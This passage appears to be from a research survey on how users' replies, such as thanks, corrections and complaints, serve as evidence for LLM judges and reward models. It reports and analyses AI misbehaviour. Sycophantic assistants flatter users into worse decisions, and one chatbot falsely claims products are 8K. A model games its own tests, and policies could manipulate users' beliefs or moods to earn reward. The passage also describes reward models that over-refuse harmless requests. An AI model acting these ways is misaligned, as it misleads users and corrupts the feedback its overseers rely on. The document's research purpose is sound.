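Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Δ_thanks estimates w, the amount that thanks adds to the score in the earlier model of the suit question. Suppose a judge who scores from 1 to 10 gives version B an average of 5.5 with a neutral reply and 7.3 with a grateful one. The difference is 1.8 points on a scale that spans 9, so w is about 0.2. That falls between the two earlier thresholds, one third for the judge who knew more about tax and one seventh for the judge who knew less. These scores are also invented, but a real swap test could provide measured ones.

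Siro and colleagues compared scores with the real reply shown and hidden, which doesn't isolate the same effect. In real conversations, good answers tend to get better reactions, and reactions often contain information, so a score may fall when the judge sees the reply because the judge learned something from it. Inserting the same set of replies after both good and bad answers removes the link between answer quality and reaction. It is especially important to include wrong answers like version B.

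The inserted reply should be the last message in the transcript. If it comes earlier, the assistant's next message will have been a response to something else. For example, a judge might see an angry complaint followed by a cheerful list of train times and mark the assistant down for ignoring the complaint. That criticism would be fair, but the lower score would not measure the judge's sensitivity to anger. A copy with no reply would also help, since some judges may read a bare "OK." as mild displeasure.

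If the judges are human, different people should score the different copies, because anyone who sees the same answer twice with opposite reactions will soon guess what the experiment is about. A single model can score all the copies if each is scored in a new session. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the individual differences divided by the square root of the number of conversations. If that standard deviation is one point on a ten-point scale, 400 conversations give a standard error of 0.05 points, so even a small effect could be detected with fairly few conversations.

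Averages aren't enough, as the relevance ratings for films show. Suppose a judge gives medical answers higher scores when the user says thanks, but gives tax answers lower ones. Its Δ_thanks could be close to zero even though reactions affect nearly every score. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the differences and how often a reaction reverses the order of two answers. In the suit example, thanks could raise the reassuring answer's score while the complaint lowers the honest answer's score. The reassuring answer would then gain Δ_thanks − Δ_anger relative to the honest one, where Δ_anger is negative.

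The test also needs a check that the judge responds to the answers themselves. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept a health conversation and a scoring criterion fixed, and replaced an answer that met the criterion with one that violated it. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge was a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and some of the generated answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Still, a judge like that could pass the swap test just because it is insensitive to most of what it reads. A small effect from the user's reply is reassuring only if changing the quality of the answer has a much larger effect.

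*RankJudge* (2026), an existing benchmark, could supply suitable conversations. It gives a judge two conversations, one of which contains exactly one flawed assistant message. The judge has to pick the better conversation, classify the flaw and say which round contains it. A researcher could put the flaw in the last round, follow it with thanks in one copy and a neutral reply in another, and count how often the judge finds it in each. This would show whether thanks make the judge more likely to miss a mistake, which an overall score might not reveal.

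### Separating facts from mood

Suppose that after version B the designer replies, "That's wrong. The tax office's website says I can't deduct a suit I could wear anywhere." A judge who lowers the score may have learned the rule from her. If she had replied, "You're useless," the judge would have learned only that she was unhappy. If an angry reply also corrects the assistant, a single score difference can't show whether the judge responded to the anger or the correction.

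The solution is to vary the fact and the mood separately. For version B, the four replies might be:

| | Flat tone | Warm tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new fact | "OK." | "Oh, that's wonderful, thank you so much!" |
| New fact | "The tax office says suits don't count." | "Thank you so much! The tax office says suits don't count, though." |

Comparing replies within a row shows the effect of mood, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of the fact. A judge who uses replies only as evidence about the suit rule should lower the score when the fact appears, whatever the tone. A judge who raises the score for the warm replies is responding to the designer's relief. Researchers could build the same table with angry replies, and should use several wordings of each reply, because the phrasing of a one-line challenge had a large effect on Kim and Khashabi's models.

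A user's mood is sometimes evidence about the answer. If a user asks for help with a program and replies "Thank you, finally!", the program probably ran. Whether a judge is right to raise the score therefore depends on what the user could have known when replying. The suit question is a cleaner test because the judge can't learn anything about tax law from the designer's relief.

Neither human experiment separated the user's mood from the information in the reply. One caller in Eskenazi and colleagues' bus data says, "Not Forbes and Shady! Forbes and Murray", which expresses irritation but also shows that the system had the wrong street corner. In Siro and colleagues' study, "I have already watched that" may sound disappointed, but it also gives a good reason to rate the recommendation as less useful. The lower scores in both experiments could come largely from such information rather than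 from mood. The rise in interestingness is harder to explain that way, because a worker learns almost nothing from "you are funny" except that the user was amused.

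## When is a user's reaction good evidence about the answer?

A user's reaction is evidence about an answer when it is more likely after a good answer than after a bad answer that looks the same to the judge. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(reaction | the answer is good) / P(reaction | the answer is bad)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge learns nothing from the reaction. The ratio is about 1 when the designer gives thanks for being told she can deduct her suit, because she can't tell whether that's true. Suppose instead that users run a script and report success 90% of the time when it works and 5% when it doesn't. These invented figures give a ratio of 18, so a judge who thought the script had a 50% chance of working should raise that to about 95% after reading a report of success.

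### Six kinds of reaction

Judges rarely know what a user knew when they replied, so they can't calculate this ratio for a real conversation. But they can ask how much of the reaction they could check without relying on the user's beliefs or feelings. The table starts with the reactions that are easiest to check.

| Reaction | Example | What a judge can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report of an outcome | "I ran it and all twelve tests pass." | Whether the code passes the tests |
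| Specific correction | "The tax office says suits don't count." | What the tax office says |
| Repeated or rephrased request | "I asked about train fares, not the suit." | Whether the assistant answered the request |
| Agreement | "That makes sense, I only wear it for work." | Any reason the user gives |
| Thanks | "Thank you so much!" | Nothing about the answer |
| Mood | "I feel so much better now." | Nothing about the answer |

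Even the reactions that provide the best evidence can mislead. A user may run the wrong file, and a tax office may accept a return without examining it. A user's correction may be wrong, though it still shows the judge where to look. Users also repeat requests because they dislike a correct answer, or because the assistant rightly refused. The judge can usually tell these cases apart by rereading the assistant's message.

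Agreement is harder to use because the assistant may have caused the belief the user is expressing. An accountant who says "that's right" about the suit is drawing on knowledge she had before the conversation, but the judge would have to know she is an accountant. Mood is usually the weakest evidence, but if somebody asks for comfort after a funeral, "I feel better" reports the outcome they wanted.

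A message can also contain several of these reactions. "Thanks, it works now!" combines thanks with an outcome, and a judge should treat the two parts differently. Existing classifications often don't separate thanks from outcomes. For example, one taxonomy that researchers use to find feedback in conversation logs has four negative categories and one positive category, which includes both "Great, thanks" and "That worked".

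### What users know that judges miss

Corrections are the strongest case for using replies. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether feedback helps a model fix its answers and whether an automated judge detects the improvement.

The researchers took 500 difficult questions on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four corrupted versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error. One reversed cause and effect. Another left out an essential detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user. A third replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and the fourth reversed a logical condition. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback in the style of a hurried user, such as "Other way around, X causes Y."

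Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every corrupted answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the error, using the feedback that described the right fix. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations, with complaints, corrections and repeated requests that users had written themselves.

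| Answers | Revising model | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback | Judge chose the repaired answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Corrupted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For Qwen3-8B on corrupted answers, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%, which differ from the figures in its text, so the gain is between 32 and 35 percentage points.

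The last column comes from a separate test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the question and both revisions, but not the feedback, and chose the better revision or declared a tie. It covers only cases where the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so a good judge would have scored 100%. On the real conversations that Gemini 3 Flash revised, the judge preferred the revision that had not fixed the problem 62.8% of the time.

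Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models have trouble judging answers to problems they can't solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much more capable than Qwen3-8B, so it could recognize most of the fixes that Qwen needed help to find in the corrupted answers. It has less of an advantage over Gemini 3 Flash. To test the idea, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions of corrupted answers. Flash chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Revisions written without feedback also contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored.

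If this is right, users sometimes supply the information a fixed judge lacks, as the designer does when she quotes the tax office.

Models repaired more corrupted answers when the feedback was more specific. Feedback that gave the fix raised Qwen3-8B's repair rate by 31.6 points, feedback that only pointed out the problem raised it by 16.7, and a bare complaint such as "Wrong" or "Nope" raised it by 10.3. The same three kinds of feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate by about 9, 6 and 3 points. But bare complaints lowered Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6% on answers that reversed cause and effect.

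These gains were measured in an experiment where every answer contained an error, so every complaint was justified. It can't show what happens when a user objects to a correct answer, as the designer did in version A. This is a serious gap because models often abandon correct answers when challenged.

The real conversations do include mistaken users, but their results are harder to trust. Nobody had established the right answers, so the checker decided whether each revision did what the user asked. A revision that told the designer she could deduct her suit after all might pass. Human annotators agreed with the checker only weakly on these cases (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 on corrupted answers). The judge's scores of 34% and 54% depend on the same checker, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be cases where the user was wrong or the revision hadn't solved the problem.

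The researchers also removed positive feedback because they wanted to repair answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a user's thanks indicate a good answer. It provides good evidence that corrections are informative about the answer, and some evidence that complaints are.

### An earlier study with mixed results

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much less benefit. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. Where a user had been dissatisfied, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one from the question alone and one after also seeing the old answer and the user's feedback.

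A reward model then compared the two answers. On the LMSYS conversations, it rated the answer written with feedback higher in only 19% of comparisons when it scored the answers against the question alone, and in 48% when the feedback was also included.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on both kinds of new answer. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench contains longer and more complicated requests. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations where users had complained:

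| Model and benchmark | Trained on answers from scratch | Trained on answers using feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped on the short questions in MT-Bench but hurt on the complicated ones in WildBench, where Mistral did much worse. With LMSYS conversations, only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench, and both models again did worse on WildBench.

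Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation, arguing that Liu's reward model missed real repairs, as their own judge did. The rise from 19% to 48% fits this explanation, because it came when the reward model was given feedback showing what the user had wanted. Even then, the figure was slightly less than half. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models, so they have no direct evidence about the losses on WildBench. A language model scored that benchmark too, so the same error may have contributed to the losses, but this is a guess.

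Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason. WildBench requests tend to be clear already, and a model that learns to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

A user's reaction may also reflect a personal preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. This is useful for helping that user, but it doesn't mean the recipe was faulty. A model trained on all the feedback could learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove feedback based on preferences like this, and it kept only 47.9% of the real cases. Liu and colleagues left differing preferences to later work.

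The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a correction can be very useful for fixing the answer it refers to but a poor guide to answering other people.

Praise looked worse than complaints in Liu's data. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A judge who treated this praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for complying.

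### Satisfied users who are worse off

A user's thanks can be poor evidence that an answer was good, because people often can't tell whether advice has helped them. This is true even though most users who say thanks aren't trying to manipulate the chatbot.

The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

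Participants rated the supportive replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. Those replies also left them more convinced that they were in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10%. In their letters to the other person, 50% of people who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants often described the supportive model as objective or fair, so a transcript could easily contain praise for the model's honesty.

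The size of these effects partly reflects the comparison with critical replies. The experiments had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as support. According to the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the critical chatbot in the third experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have disliked being condemned. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some of the people who felt more certain afterwards may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people prefer answers that mislead them, although the standard for judging those disputes was the opinion of Reddit users.

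Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation: those that might distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user handed a moral judgment over to the assistant, and those in which the user handed over a personal decision. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

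We can't tell from these ratings how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask an assistant to settle questions about their relationships may also rate more generously in general. Still, we would expect lower ratings if users noticed and disliked this kind of answer, and Sharma and colleagues found higher ones in every subject area they examined.

They also found a smaller number of users who seemed to have been harmed already. Some had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and wrote things like "you've opened my eyes" and "thank you for saving the day Claude". These conversations had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Other users had acted against their own values by sending a message the assistant wrote for them, and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up ratings in those conversations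 was well below average.

The classification makes some of this difference inevitable. The researchers identified the first group by signs that users had accepted the assistant's claims, and the second often by signs of regret, so the second group was likely to be less happy. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people gave better evidence once they had seen what the advice led to.

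A controlled experiment avoids that problem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop for products whose features they couldn't see. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about the feature and the price. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

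Half of the participants used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on ratings given before the outcome. The other half used a version trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. A larger language model supplied both sets of ratings.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
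| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Benefit was −1 if the person bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, benefit was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid.

Before the outcome, participants liked the two chatbots about equally, so a judge who relied on their satisfaction would have seen almost no difference. But the first chatbot left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that claims two televisions have 8K resolution when neither does.

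The researchers also tested whether a person's first rating predicted how much they benefited. It did for the chatbot trained in hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). With about 100 people per chatbot, this doesn't prove the ratings had become useless, but it is what we would expect if training on a reaction makes that reaction a weaker sign of a good answer.

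### Which reactions keep their value when they earn a reward

Liang and colleagues explain the difference in terms of prediction. Before the outcome, a user has to judge advice by what they expect to happen. In simplified form,

immediate rating = E[U(s)], averaged over what the user believes about s

where s is the state of the world, such as the television's real resolution, and U is how much the user would benefit in that state. The chatbot can raise this rating by changing what the user believes about s. A rating after the outcome depends much more on the real s, and describing a television as 8K doesn't improve its resolution.

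Thanks, agreement and improved mood are the reactions most likely to lose their value as evidence when a model is rewarded for them. The assistant can produce all of them by changing what the user believes or feels, without improving the answer. They may be reasonable evidence before a model is trained to produce them, and much weaker evidence afterwards.

Reports of outcomes are more reliable, as long as the outcome is hard to fake. In the earlier example, users report success for 90% of working scripts and 5% of broken ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. If training teaches the assistant to write code that hides its own errors, users might report success for 45% of broken scripts, and the ratio would fall to 2. This worry is realistic, since the model in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment learned to write trivially easy tests for its own code. A judge who can run the code on better tests doesn't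 have to rely on the user's report.

Outcome reports also depend on timing, because a judge can use an outcome only if the user learns of it and returns to the same conversation to report it. The designer may not hear from the tax office until a year after the conversation ends, and in Sharma's data, most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them in the last message.

Specific corrections are probably the most durable evidence, because the judge can check the claim without knowing why the user made it. The absence of a correction is much less reliable. Suppose users object to 40% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and the assistant then learns to sound so certain that three quarters of both kinds of objection disappear. Users would now object to 10% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones, so an objection would still be 20 times as likely after a wrong answer. But silence, which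 was 1.6 times as likely after a right answer, would now be only 1.1 times as likely. A judge can therefore keep learning from the corrections users make, but should not give the assistant much credit when there are none.

A repeated request is only partly reliable evidence about the answer. When a user asks the same thing again, the judge can check whether the assistant ignored the question or gave a correct answer that the user disliked. When the user stops asking, the assistant may have answered well, or the user may have given up.

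## How do user replies enter the reward in current training methods?

The designer's reply, "You've saved me a fortune", could affect training in four ways. A judge could read it when scoring the conversation. Developers could turn it into a label and train a reward model on many such labels. A model could use it to revise the assistant's answer into the one it should have given, and the policy could learn from the revision. The training procedure could also convert the reply into a small reward for the assistant message just before it.

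Whether training gives the assistant an incentive to influence a user depends largely on which model wrote the message the user replied to. If the policy being trained wrote it and a grateful reply raises the reward, training strengthens whatever made the user grateful. If an older model wrote it and developers train a new policy on the log, the new policy can't change that user's reply. The reply then affects only what the new policy learns to tell other people.

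### A judge reads the reply

A judge's instructions can refer to the other person's mood. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) concerns calls in which a negotiator for a travel platform asks hotels to lower their room prices. The judge, a language model, reads each call and starts from a score of 0. It deducts 5 points if the hotel's representative is agitated and the negotiator ignores this and keeps pushing on price. It also deducts 5 if the representative is calm and the negotiator doesn't push. The final score, which is never above zero, serves as a training reward.

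The judge uses the representative's mood to decide what the negotiator should have done, and gives no points for a good mood itself. A negotiator who always follows the rules therefore gets the same score whether she is calm or angry. But a policy that is better at soothing people than at bargaining could gain by upsetting her first, if no other rule penalized this and the policy conducted the earlier part of the call itself. The judge's instructions are to concentrate on the negotiator's last message, and if everything before that message comes from a log, the policy has no influence on her mood.

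Some judges divide credit among messages instead of deducting points. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes a comparison method for math tutoring in which a language model reads the whole conversation, the problem and its solution, then gives each assistant message a share of the credit. The shares must add up to 1. If the user writes "Oh, now I get it!", the judge may give the preceding explanation a larger share, but other messages then get less. Pleasing the user can therefore change which messages training strengthens, but not the total credit. The judge can also check the explanation against the solution.

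When a user's anger is justified, a judge has good reason to read it. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a customer who asks where his food is. The assistant apologizes, twice tells him he can't have a refund, and then promises one after he writes "This is literally useless." A language model scores each assistant message on four qualities, including fluency and whether the message suits the current stage of the conversation. It could find the contradiction about refunds without reading the customer's complaints, so this example doesn't show how much his anger affects the scores.

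When the policy conducts the whole conversation and a judge scores the finished transcript, the policy can raise its reward for that conversation by changing the user's state. A swap test on the judge would measure how much the reward rises.

### The reply becomes a label

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions, without paying anyone to compare answers. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify the messages users sent after each answer in WildChat conversations. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read some of the neutral messages and found that about 86% of those were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

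For the full dataset, the classifier sorted messages into five classes:

| Reaction | Example from the classifier's instructions | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You forgot to mention the limitations." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "What is the formula for X?" | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
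| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

Because positive reactions were scarce, the researchers also relabeled about 12,310 neutral messages as positive if the user had reacted positively within two turns while writing about something similar. This increased the number of positive examples by 29%, and in a check of 20 cases the researchers judged the relabeling sound in 90%. A single "thank you" can therefore improve the labels of nearby answers regardless of their quality.

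When the user's message is unclear, the instructions allow the classifier to base the label on the assistant's answer, recording positive engagement if the answer is good or rejection if it is poor. Some labels may therefore reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the answer rather than the user's reaction.

After dropping the remaining neutral messages, Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 examples. Each one contains the earlier conversation, the user's request, the assistant's answer and a label from 1 to 4. The reward model sees the first three and learns to predict the label. Its score is the expected label:

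R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives version B of the suit answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a score of 3.0, and version A probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a score of 2.3. The designer's reaction can matter even though her reply isn't part of the reward model's input, because the model predicts how pleased she will be from how earlier users reacted to similar answers. If those users liked hearing that they could deduct their clothes, version B scores well.

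The labels also contain information about quality. The larger of the two reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to stylish ones, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than seven of the eight.

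Users also complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b look for these complaints among the negative reactions, and corrected about 572 labels. They then retrained the smaller reward model (4 billion parameters), leaving out this step, the relabeling of neutral messages, or both. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the right answer.

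| Training data | Sensitive request, refusal is right | Ordinary request, helping is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without relabeled neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either step | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The 572 corrections make up about 0.3% of the data, yet without them the reward model usually preferred to answer a dangerous request. But with them, it more often preferred to refuse a harmless one. The exact size of the corrections' effect is uncertain, because accuracy on refusals also fell by 22 points when the researchers left out the relabeled neutral messages. Those messages have no obvious connection with refusals, so this measure may be sensitive to almost any change in the data. Still, we would expect an effect in this direction from users who want an answer and don't get one.

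Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 stored prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model picked the answers.

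No user took part in this training, so the policy could not change a user's state. It could learn only to write what had pleased earlier users. In a longer conversation, though, an early compliment could raise the score of a later answer, because the reward model's input would include the user's earlier reactions.

### The reply guides a better answer

Some methods reduce a user's correction to a numerical label. "The tax office says suits don't count" and "Not very helpful" could both become a 2 or a 1, although only the first explains what went wrong. Other methods use the wording of the reply to improve the answer.

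Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model first finds messages in which the user repeats a request and adds feedback. The policy uses that feedback to revise its earlier answer, and the revision is paired with the original as the preferred answer. A reward model discards revisions that it rates below the original, and a further filter removes low-quality examples. The policy then trains on the remaining pairs with DPO. It also receives a short description of the user's preferences, which a language model writes from that user's past conversations.

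Much of the improvement came from filtering. Unfiltered revisions improved results by 2.5 points on an evaluation built from real users' requests and by 3.3 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 points with filtering. The unfiltered revisions may have helped less because of how the researchers prepared the data. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages from WildChat but had Llama write new assistant messages. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer might therefore follow an answer from Llama that didn't have the same fault.

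The designer's complaint in version A shows why the filter matters. Asked to make the honest answer more helpful, the policy might write that she can deduct the suit. A reward model that can detect the tax error would discard this revision. One that can't might keep it, and DPO would then train the policy to prefer version B to version A. Her thanks in version B would produce no pair, so the false answer would go uncorrected.

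The method can also work with complaints that don't contain the solution. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed to steps in math solutions that human annotators had marked as wrong, without saying how to fix them. Training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Every complaint in this experiment was justified, but real users' complaints sometimes aren't.

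Jin and colleagues trained on stored messages, so the policy couldn't gain by changing those users' minds. But they also suggest running RLHI continuously on a deployed model, where an assistant that talked users out of complaining would avoid having its answers marked as rejected.

The second method uses a reward model to rank 64 possible answers by how well they fit the description of the user's preferences, so it doesn't need a complaint. The user's state can still affect the reward, but more slowly. If an assistant gets the designer used to reassuring answers, a new description may record that she likes reassurance, and later training will reward more of it.

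Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out both the reward model and the written revision. Their method asks how likely the original answer would have been if the model had known what the user was going to say. Let x be the conversation so far, y the answer and o the user's next message. The steps are:

1. The policy writes y, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the procedure records each token's probability.
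2. After the user replies, the same model receives x again, with o added as a future message that should guide its answer.
3. The model doesn't write anything new. It calculates how likely each token of the old answer is now.
4. Training strengthens the tokens that have become more likely and weakens those that have become less likely.

The training signal for token i is

A_i = log [P(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

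For example, a user asks whether water is wet, the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it should have said only yes or no. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words. If the probability of a token falls by half, its signal is log 0.5, or about −0.69. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing, which is useful because many replies are neutral.

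The outcome is harder to predict for the designer's complaint in version A. A model that is sure of the tax rule might lower the probability only of the blunt wording, but one that gives in to pressure might lower the probability of "not deductible". Training would then weaken the true part of the answer. Kim and Khashabi found that models often give in when users challenge correct answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's unstated reward for it minus a normalizing term. But the user, like a participant rater, responds after the answer may have affected them. If the policy learns from live conversations, the designer's relief at version B can therefore reinforce version B.

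The main experiments used old logs, so the models in training couldn't influence the users. After training on about 50,000 exchanges from conversations rich in feedback, Qwen3-8B scored 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 49.3, and 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, up from 83.9. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse on hard math and coding prompts. When trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on both tests, but by less.

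In live experiments with simulated users, the method adapted quickly to a user's preferred style. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behavior too. This is desirable when people change their minds for their own reasons. But the method adapts in the same way to a preference the assistant caused, and the researchers warn that it can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

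In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) turn a user's complaint into explicit rules, such as "use an accessible style", and have the system revise its answer to follow them. When the model would not have predicted a rule, the system can't determine whether the user is wrong or has information the model lacks. The researchers therefore have the model predict the rules before it receives the feedback. If its predictions are close for a group of similar requests, they train it directly on the revised answers. If not, they train a separate critic that suggests changes to a draft. This is cautious, but the most valuable corrections are often the ones the model didn't predict, and the designer's message about the tax office might be one of them.

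A purchase can replace the user's words as a sign of success. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained on logs from deployed shopping assistants. They first rewarded the policy for giving a high rank to the product the user eventually bought. They then gave a second copy of the model the user's next message and trained the policy to match that copy's word probabilities, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do. If the conversation had ended, they instead told the copy whether the user had bought anything. The new policy can't change those past purchases, but it can learn from purchases that an older assistant encouraged with false claims, like those in the television experiment by Liang and colleagues.

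### The reply gives credit to the message before it

A single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which of the assistant's messages helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), a method that uses the simulated user's reactions to infer which messages did.

The assistant handles customer-service requests, such as changes to a flight booking, by talking to the user and operating software tools. At the end, a program checks whether the assistant completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The assistant attempts each task several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average across those attempts. An above-average attempt gets a positive value, which applies equally to everything the assistant wrote in that attempt.

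FACA adds a second value for each stretch of the assistant's work between two user messages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the user, and with every reply it also produces a private label for what the user is doing. FACA converts the labels into numbers:

| What the simulated user does | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Confirms a proposal, gives requested information or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
| Gives a vague or malformed reply | 0 |
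| Asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind | −1 |

It then compares each value with the values from other attempts at the same point in the conversation, and adds half of the result to the value for the whole attempt:

A = A_outcome + 0.5 × A_reaction

Suppose that, of eight attempts, five get +1 for the second reply and three get −1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97. A positive reaction is then worth (1 − 0.25) / 0.97, or about 0.77, and FACA adds about half of that, 0.39. For a negative reaction, it subtracts about 0.65.

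Across nine sets of customer-service tasks, FACA produced a higher average success rate than the same training without the reaction values. The rate was 40.57% rather than 34.66% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 52.73% rather than 42.51% for a 14-billion-parameter model. FACA did better in all three training runs at each size.

Two sets of telecom tasks account for about 64% of the smaller model's gain and 97% of the larger model's. In these tasks, the user changes settings on a phone and reports what happened, so the replies often show whether the last instruction worked. On one set of retail tasks, the larger model's success rate fell from 69.0% to 62.3%. These results fit the earlier comparison of reactions, in which outcome reports were the most informative replies.

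Control experiments with the smaller model, each based on one run, show that the content and timing of the reactions matter:

| Reaction values | Average success | Telecom success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.70% | 30.26% |
| Matched to the preceding message | 39.37% | 47.37% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.92% | 29.39% |
| Randomized | 32.66% | 26.32% |
| Reversed in sign | 15.08% | 17.11% |

The entire gain disappeared when the researchers shifted or randomized the reactions, so extra variation in the reward from message to message was not enough to produce the gain.

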